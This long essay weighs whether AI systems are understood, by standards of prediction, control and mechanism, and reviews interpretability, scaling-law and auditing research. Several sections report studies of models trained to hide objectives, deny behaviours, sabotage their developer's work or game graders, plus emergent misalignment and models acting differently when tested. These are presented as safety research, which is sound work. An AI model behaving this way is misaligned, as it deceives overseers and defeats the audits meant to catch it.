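The biologists would begin by raising money for a large supply of identical working radios. They would open these, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happened. A lucky researcher would find a wire without which the music stops. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which the field would name the Most Important Component. A student in a rival laboratory would then find a graphite object that also seems essential, and would show that the radio can play without the rod. The two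 laboratories would quarrel until somebody discovered a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs. (The rod and the graphite object are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

In the end, the biologists would have a catalogue of every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. If one component had burnt out, they could see that it looked different from its counterparts in the working radios, and replace it. But some components are adjustable. If several were out of tune, they would still look normal and be connected normally, so the catalogue would not help.

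A trained repairman could fix the radio in either case, which Lazebnik attributed to the language engineers use. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so an engineer can calculate what the radio should be doing. It also lets her recognise familiar units, such as an amplifier, in a device she has never seen before. Biologists' diagrams mostly showed which molecules affect which others, so Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language too.

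Neural networks are a hard case for this remedy. Researchers already have an exact, quantitative description of every weight and connection in a network, which is more than Lazebnik hoped biologists would get for a cell. They mostly lack a higher-level description, like an engineer's account of a radio in terms of amplifiers rather than individual components. Networks also have the kind of fault that defeated the imaginary biologists. A wrong answer rarely comes from a broken part, because nearly all of a network's parts are adjustable and the fault is usually in how training has set them.

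AI developers have a method that nobody can use on a radio. They can train the network on examples of the behaviour they want, which adjusts all the weights together, without having to find out which ones were wrong.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers the best case for the view that people can manage a system well without knowing its mechanism. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania, and tested this by injecting patients' urine into guinea pigs. He used a lithium salt in some experiments because it dissolved easily, and noticed that lithium made the animals placid. He began giving lithium to patients in 1948 and reported the next year that all ten of those with mania had improved.

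Cade's theory of mania was wrong, and the guinea pigs may simply have been ill from the lithium. But controlled trials, beginning with one that Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark published in 1954, showed that the drug worked. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mania in 1970. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, yet they still don't agree on how it steadies mood.

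Surgeons have operated on patients under general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Researchers know some of the receptors on which these drugs act, but do not fully understand how this makes a person unconscious. Anaesthetists still put patients under and wake them up every day, adjusting the dose from minute to minute. American law requires a drug's maker to show that the drug is safe and effective, but not to explain why it works.

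By the operational standard, doctors therefore understand these treatments fairly well. The usual reply is that a trial supports using a drug only under conditions like those of the trial. Lithium is also an example of what can happen under other conditions. In the late 1940s, American companies sold lithium chloride as a salt substitute to people on low-salt diets, many of whom had heart disease. Some of the people who used it died, because the kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of sodium, and it builds up to poisonous levels.

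Doctors who know this can foresee other dangers. Ibuprofen and some diuretics also reduce how much lithium the kidneys remove, so patients who take them need a lower dose or more frequent blood tests. This knowledge is mechanistic, but it concerns how lithium leaves the body, not how it affects mood. Doctors could use the drug more safely once they understood the part of the process that varies between patients, even without a full explanation of how the drug works.

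The argument from trials is weaker for AI than for drugs. Lithium will be the same substance next year, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next. Users also give models far more varied instructions than any test includes. And a language model, unlike lithium, may behave differently if it picks up signs that somebody is testing it.

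### Repairing a mistake about 9.11

Language models used to be bad at identifying the bigger number between 9.9 and 9.11. In 2024 the research lab Transluce corrected this mistake inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the researchers had recorded which texts activated each of the model's neurons most strongly, and had trained another AI model to summarise the results in English. They then asked Llama which number was bigger and got the answer 9.11.

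Some of the neurons that fired strongly had summaries about the attacks of 11 September 2001, about dates in general or about Bible verses. This made the mistake understandable, since 11 September comes after 9 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, Llama gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration. It was the first time he had seen anyone find an unwanted influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a problem. He added that the same repair would have been trivial if the mistake had been in a five-line Python program. A user of Transluce's tool later reported a similar success. Llama's original answer was that "berry" contains no r's, and neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the answer changed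 to two.

A successful repair proves that the intervention changes the answer, but the diagnosis behind it may still be wrong or incomplete. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, repaired nearly the same mistake in the same model but gave a different diagnosis, that the format of the question caused it. Llama answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but answered correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval copied the attention patterns at one layer from the simpler format into the other, and the mistake disappeared.

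Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its answers, so the trials were close to being one trial repeated. The question-and-answer format led to mistakes on only two of five pairs of numbers, and the repair failed on one of those, the pair 10.9 and 10.11.

Sandoval's results also cast doubt on the explanation based on dates and verses. 8.12 comes after 8.7 both as a date and as a Bible verse, yet Llama compared the two numbers correctly in both formats Sandoval tested. Perhaps 9.11 is special because so many texts mention the September 11 attacks, or perhaps each diagnosis describes part of the cause. Someone repairing the model would also want to know which other inputs the same fault affects.

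Retraining can repair a mistake without anyone diagnosing its cause. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested small language models on comparing numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A linear probe recovered the correct answer from the model's activations 95% of the time, so the activations contained information that the model's answers often didn't reflect. Ordinary training on examples raised the model's score to 96% without anyone having to find where that information was lost.

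Yuchi and colleagues then added the probe to the training, rewarding a model for representing the comparison clearly as well as for answering correctly. This raised the average score of seven models from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama's fell slightly. Looking inside the models therefore brought a modest further gain, but most of the improvement came from the blind method. All the test questions had the same form as the training questions, so the scores don't measure how well either repair works on questions of other forms.

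### Looking for a fault nobody has reported

The wrong answer about 9.11 was obvious, but developers worry more about faults that don't show in ordinary use, such as an aim they never meant a model to have. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere turned the search for such an aim into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then had to find out what was wrong with the model.

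Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and it failed. This suggests that access to the inside of a system helps people diagnose it, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The training data included documents written to teach the model about the graders' mistakes, and a hidden aim that arose by accident would probably leave less obvious traces.

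Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and tended to stick with its first guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. To succeed, the agents needed tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data.

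A larger test was less encouraging for tools that look inside a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models were also trained to deny these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses, only one of which had to be right.

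| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model continue many different pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the tools that read or alter activations did as well as the best tools for prompting. Part of the trouble was that the investigating agent overlooked good clues from some tools or could not tell them from noise. The results also depended a lot on how the researchers had taught the hidden behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded up to 87% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. Anthropic's researchers have since reported better results with a tool that turns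 activations into English sentences, so these figures are better evidence about particular tools than about whether looking inside a model can help.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the checks that Anthropic makes before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent had about 2,100 conversations with each of the five. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

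The agent's summaries and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but the evidence got lost among thousands of conversations in which all five models sometimes behaved oddly. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues stress that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide. A model that concealed its intentions, or noticed it was being tested, would be harder to catch.

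In each of these exercises, somebody had planted the fault and could check the auditors' answer. Developers have no known answer to check against when a fault arises on its own, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that planted faults may differ from those in real models. If auditors find nothing in a new model, its developers can't tell whether it has no hidden fault or the auditors missed one.

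## How well the behaviour of language models can be predicted

The predictive standard is fairly easy to apply to language models, because forecasters can check their predictions as soon as the model runs. Their accuracy depends heavily on what they try to predict. Developers can estimate a model's average error before they finish training it. But when researchers trained a model to write insecure code in 2025, it began to recommend crime and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure, which surprised even specialists.

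### Average error

A model's loss is its average surprise at the next token, usually measured on text it did not see in training. Scaling laws predict this number from the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation that goes into training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

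where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too few training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss in units of about 1.44 bits.

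DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher. The formula gives the expected loss for Gopher and for Chinchilla, a smaller model that takes roughly the same computation to train because it uses much more text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for too few weights | 0.052 | 0.083 |
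| Penalty for too few tokens | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. These losses correspond to giving the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14.4% and 13.6%, respectively. When DeepMind trained Chinchilla, it did beat Gopher. Chinchilla was about four times as large as any model used to fit the formula.

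The constants are given to more decimal places than their certainty justifies. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed the data and found that these values fitted it poorly. With Epoch's values, Chinchilla is still ahead, but by less than half as much.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a bolder forecast, of the model's final loss. The researchers fitted a curve of loss against computation to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made their prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its partial results, and it closely matched the final loss. This satisfies the rule that forecasters must commit to a prediction before anyone runs the case.

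Loss still falls as developers use more data and computation, but each scaling law holds only for a particular way of training. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text was a fixed sample of company code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. (These can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the text and the tokens differ.)

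Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. Nobody could have predicted this timing from GPT-4's scaling law, because the timing depended on what OpenAI chose to build and what its researchers discovered.

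### Scores on particular tasks

The difference in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is tiny. Yet on a broad exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60%. The formula does not predict the size of that gap in exam scores.

Many tests make performance hard to predict because they give no credit for partial success. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance is 80%, the model gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. If accuracy per digit improves gradually as models grow, someone who scored only whole answers would see small models almost always fail and larger ones suddenly improve. Researchers call such sudden improvements emergence, and some disappear when the test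 gives partial credit.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A small model might give the right option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 25%, and so get the mark. A larger model might give the right option 40% but the same wrong option 45%, and so lose the mark. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, as its lower loss would suggest, but it scores worse.

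Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow a simple curve in practice. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted the formula

*y* = *a* × e^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *y* is the score, *x* measures how badly the model predicts text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the others, scores got worse as models improved at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

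The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a conversational question-answering task. Models trained on the first collection looked better than those trained on the second when loss was measured on ordinary web pages, but worse when it was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three. On a test of common sense, for example, one group's scores rose smoothly while the other's went up and down. The groups had formatted the questions differently and offered different numbers of possible answers.

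The 39% figure probably understates what careful forecasters can do. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and small models often do little better than guessing on hard tasks, which hides any trend. In one case, Lourie and colleagues could attribute a missing trend to the narrow range of models that one group had tested. They also say that better methods of measuring and fitting might make these forecasts routine, as training neural networks has become.

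Some forecasts of particular scores have been accurate. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI used models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation to predict how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems. The predictions were mostly close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems and the forecast left out the 15 hardest. In 2024 Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on a test of school science. It first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, and then converted this into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low.

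The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. A developer can therefore predict a new model's abilities from those of an older model with the same loss and training data. But she can't use this method to predict what a model will do when its loss is lower than that of any earlier model, because the curve relating ability to loss may bend or jump beyond the last measured point.

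OpenAI doesn't know in advance which new abilities each flagship model will have. Pachocki writes that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but this forecast rules out very little because it doesn't specify which ones. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

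### Success on a single question

A model's average score says little about whether it will answer a particular question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict this from what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, most of which cover an ability, such as logical reasoning, or a field of knowledge, such as social science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

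One example is a classic psychology puzzle. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A few scales cover features that make a question harder without demanding more ability, such as its length or how unusual it is. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (collections of tests).

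Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and the gap between the two levels gives a reason for the failure. They made their most accurate forecasts by training a separate statistical program for each model to estimate the model's chance of success from the question's levels.

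These forecasts were scored by AUROC, which is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who gives every question the model's overall success rate scores 0.5. The table's averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Using the scales | Using a language model trained to forecast | Using only vectors for the question's words |
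|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales also gave probabilities of success that were close to the actual success rates. The two differed by about one percentage point on average on familiar tasks and by about four on unfamiliar benchmarks.

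Almost any idea of which questions are hard is enough to beat the baseline of 0.5. The language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to forecast success is a tougher comparison. It matched the scales on familiar tasks but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The scales' advantage there is more interesting than its size suggests, because on unfamiliar tasks a forecaster can't rely on having seen similar questions.

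Stronger models were sometimes harder to predict. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Zhou and colleagues think this is largely because their collection had too few questions that were hard for the best models. The problem must be greater with current models, which fail less often on such tests.

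Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes this work and its later publication in Nature, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The 2025 paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, but these are for familiar tasks, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are right. If the 88% figure comes from these AUROCs, Microsoft's description overstates how well the method predicts performance on new tasks.

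### What people expect a model to get wrong

Most users judge what a chatbot can do from its earlier answers rather than by consulting 18 scales, and they usually rely on what they know about people. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly count the letters in a list, so people expect the same of a model.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people predict a language model's performance. They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether they thought it would get another right, collecting about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers had led people to trust them on questions where they were still unreliable.

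A 2024 study led by Lexin Zhou found that larger and more heavily trained models still made mistakes on questions that people considered easy, so users could not safely skip checking answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models were also more likely than older ones to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question, and people often failed to notice the mistakes.

These studies used models that are now old, and better models make fewer easy mistakes. The studies also mostly measure people's everyday intuitions, which are a poor guide to what a specialist could predict. McCoy and colleagues' successful prediction about letter counting, for example, came from knowing how developers train such models.

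### Asking the model to explain itself

Researchers can test whether a language model's explanations of its answers help people or other models predict its behaviour. In the method used in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a human or machine forecaster sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the question. The forecaster then reads the model's explanation and predicts again. The explanation helped if the second round of predictions is more accurate than the first, and was misleading if it is less accurate.

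Suppose a model concludes from a patient's records that he probably has heart disease, and gives his high cholesterol as the main reason. A forecaster who believes this explanation will expect a different answer for a patient with low cholesterol but otherwise identical records. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested such forecasts on similar medical data and other material, with a second language model as the forecaster. Explanations improved the forecasts for every model in the study. The paper also reports evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

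*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied two language models, one small and one large, and found that their ordinary explanations did not help forecasters predict their behaviour. The forecasters were five language models of very different strengths, and each was compared with itself when given the transcript but no explanation. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak forecasters but made strong ones less accurate, because the models often gave confident, detailed and wrong accounts of what would change their answers.

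The researchers suggest that the two studies differ because they used different kinds of tasks. A record with a few clearly labelled measurements offers few possible reasons for a model's answer, while a long transcript offers many. If they are right, explanations help most where a forecaster could also learn a lot by changing one measurement at a time and seeing how the answers change.

A false explanation can still predict a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described the textbook method, but the model had used a different one. Someone who believed the explanation would still correctly predict most of the model's answers to similar sums, because both methods give the right result. These experiments therefore test whether a model's explanations are useful for prediction, not whether they describe the mechanism.

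### A narrow lesson with wide effects

All the forecasts so far concern a finished model or a larger version of a familiar one. Developers also need to know how further training will change a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case where a small amount of training affected a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training, and they called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the treatment of people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what a bored person might do or how to make money quickly. Another language model judged the answers.

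On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Selected questions exaggerate such an effect, and on a wider set that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. That is still remarkable for a model retrained only on bad code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the retrained model told a bored user to try taking random expired medicines, and that its ideas for making money all involved theft or violence.

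Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not the explanation. Training on insecure code had almost no effect if the user in the examples had asked for it for teaching purposes. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models, so even someone who knew about the phenomenon could not assume it would be as strong in another model.

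Before publishing, Betley and colleagues also tested how unexpected their results were. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the references to Hitler. Because they didn't know which results were real, hindsight bias should have affected them less than it affects people who read about the experiment afterwards. They rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

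One explanation, obvious in hindsight, is that a model learns from the examples what sort of assistant would behave that way. An assistant would have to be malicious to give people dangerous code secretly, but not to write it for a class. This explains the result of the comparison with teaching, and predicts that the effects of training on good conduct should spread too. OpenAI researchers found in June 2026 that they do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that devoting a small share of training to honesty, fairness and similar traits improved a model on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields.

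A later experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

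The same explanation could account for this if the model had learned to be an assistant that games its graders rather than a malicious one. But the explanation then fits whether bad behaviour spreads everywhere or stays in the setting where it was learned. To predict the next case, a researcher would have to know beforehand what kind of assistant the model will learn to be from the examples.

### Forecasting which traits training will spread

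Other researchers are trying to replace such stories with equations. They mostly study reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. This resembles natural selection, with rewards in place of reproductive success.

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. In a simple model of training, the share grows at the rate

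d*p*/d*t* = *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (0.7 − 0.5),

where *t* counts training steps and *k* depends on the training method. With *k* = 1, a trait that begins in 10% of answers grows at first by 1.8 percentage points a step and reaches half of all answers after about 11 steps. A trait that begins in 0.1% of answers grows at first by only 0.02 points a step, and needs about 35 steps to reach half. A forecaster therefore has to know both how common a trait is at the start and how much reward it brings.

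*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how reinforcement learning will change a model that has already learned from example replies. Its researchers fitted a constant like *k* to one training run, then predicted how much the model would gain on each part of its reward in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, which accounts for about 62% of the variation. This was better than a baseline that used only the starting model's best result from several attempts. The report also warns that measuring traits at the start is not enough, because they can become much more or less common during reinforcement learning.

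Training can strengthen a trait that earns no reward itself. If a model's correct answers to mathematics problems also tend to be cheerful, training for correctness can make the model more cheerful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such cases with the Price equation, which biologists use to divide the change in a trait's average into two parts. Selection depends on how strongly the trait is associated with success, and transmission covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

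In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and followed three autoencoder features in its activations. One tended to be active in correct answers, one in incorrect answers, and one in neither. From the initial correlations, the researchers could tell whether a feature would become more or less active, but not by how much or along what path. Correlations can also change during training. The equation can therefore account for a change accurately once researchers have measured both of its parts, even if they could not have used it to predict that change.

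In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a related framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training set-ups, and want to find which pressures make harmful traits more common so that developers can remove the cause.

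One of its predictions is that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour the habit of trying to work out what the grader wants. A habit of pleasing the grader can earn rewards on all kinds of problems, while a trick that suits one kind earns rewards only there. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same expectation, since enough variety in its training tasks can make the habit dominant even if it is very rare at first.

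These theories require someone to name a trait and measure it before training, and nobody would have thought to measure a coding model's opinion of Hitler. The insecure code experiment is also difficult for them because the training examples contained no answers to the unrelated questions, so training had no such answers to select. In the Price equation, the change would belong to the transmission term, which the equation itself does not predict.

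*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most important part of the change in a model's weights follows nearly a straight line during training. Extending that line from an early stretch of training produced models that kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance of fully trained ones. This saves time, but to learn what further training will do, a developer still has to run the extrapolated model, which is very close to the result of that training.

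### What the forecasts use

The table compares these forecasts, and its last column shows whether the forecaster uses the model's weights or activations.

| Behaviour | How well people predict it | Baseline | Method | Uses the model's insides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of a larger model | Very closely, for a known way of training | None reported for GPT-4 | Extend a curve from smaller models | No |
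| Scores on particular tasks | 18 of 46 tasks improve smoothly | None, since this measures fit to a curve | Convert loss into a score | No |
| Success on one question | AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.5 from the overall success rate | Compare the question's demands with past results | No |
| Failures, as ordinary users expect them | Poorly enough that a stronger model can do worse on the questions they choose | Weaker models on the questions people choose for them | Judge from earlier answers | No |
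| Answers to altered questions | Better with the model's explanation in one study, but not in another | The same forecaster without the explanation | Ask the model for its reasons | No |
| Gains in reward during training | Correlation of 0.79 over 318 runs | The starting model's best result in several attempts, which predicts less well | Measure traits and rewards at the start | No |
| Changes in internal features during training | The direction, but not the amount | A feature unrelated to reward | Price equation | Yes |
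| Reasoning performance after full training | Extrapolated models keep over 96% of it | The fully trained model | Extend the change in the weights | Yes |
| Spread of a narrow habit to unrelated questions | Specialists found the best-known case highly surprising | Other possible results on the same list | Expert judgement | No |

Only two of these methods use the model's internals, and neither requires explaining how the model produces its answers. A researcher can extrapolate the weights linearly without knowing what any of them does, and can track a feature's correlation with reward without knowing how the rest of the network uses that feature.

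## Public claims that AI is poorly understood, judged by each standard

People who argue in public about whether anyone understands AI rarely say what they mean by "understand". In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, warned of digital minds "that no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter at least listed prediction and control separately. Most public claims do not distinguish the two, so it is hard to tell what would make such a claim true.

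### A claim that the problem was solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the US president in a briefing that researchers had solved the black-box problem. It later told a House of Lords inquiry into language models the same thing. Much of the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* defended open-source models. Supporters of safety rules often call AI models black boxes because nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions. The firm answered that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, but it didn't say which advancements it meant.

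The logic behind a conclusion is the series of steps that produced it, so the firm was using the mechanistic standard. By that standard its claim was false, because in 2023 the most complete explanations covered only tiny networks, such as those that did modular addition.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* records how people responded to the statement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen other people who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it. He called it "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody involved has corrected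 the record with either government. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't neutral, since they want companies to stop building more powerful AI, but the admissions they quote came from people who had supported the claim.

The claim would still be false today. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of weights an unsolved problem. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) finds that mathematicians have no systematic theory of how large networks form concepts or which kinds of reasoning will appear at a given scale.

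The firm could have defended the weaker claim that publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it. A model can be a black box because outsiders have no access to it or because nobody can make sense of its contents. Publishing the weights solves the first problem, which is worth something. *Automation Without Understanding* complains that a few private firms do most of the work on the strongest systems and give outsiders little access to them. But a person who downloads 70 billion weights still has to find out what they do.

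Solving the problem would not have ensured any model's integrity. Someone would still have to examine each model, and they might not know how to remove a bad aim if they found one.

Some claims that AI is poorly understood are hard to check. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers have achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of their chess program, but add that they didn't calculate this figure. Dario Amodei has suggested that people understand maybe 3% of how neural networks work, while Jacob Hilton's figure for top models was under 0.01%. These last two estimates differ by a factor of more than 300. Since nobody has said what is being counted or what 100% would be, all three figures are best read as "very little".

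### Whether AI is still a science

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that AI used to be a science, when early researchers tried to work out a theory of how minds think. They failed, and most of their successors instead train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. This has produced much better systems but revealed little about how they work. Soares made an exception for interpretability researchers, who he thinks are laying a foundation for a future science of artificial minds.

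Soares also described what would convince him that people understood these systems. They would predict which abilities a new system will have, find its strange weaknesses by reasoning about it before anyone found them by trial and error, and write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before. Ideally, several teams with this kind of record would have competing theories of how larger systems will think. He hoped that regulators could then follow the consensus of a real scientific field instead of choosing between rival companies' assurances.

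The first two demonstrations test prediction. The third tests mechanism, because running the training code again wouldn't count.

Soares's pessimism about predicting abilities has held up well. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, but three years later its researchers still couldn't say which new abilities would appear at which loss.

The Go program KataGo supports his claim about weaknesses. It plays better than any human, but in 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second network to beat it, which exposed that KataGo badly misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. An amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program. Nobody had predicted this weakness by thinking about how such programs work. McCoy and colleagues did predict a different weakness in advance, in letter counting, but that case is unusual.

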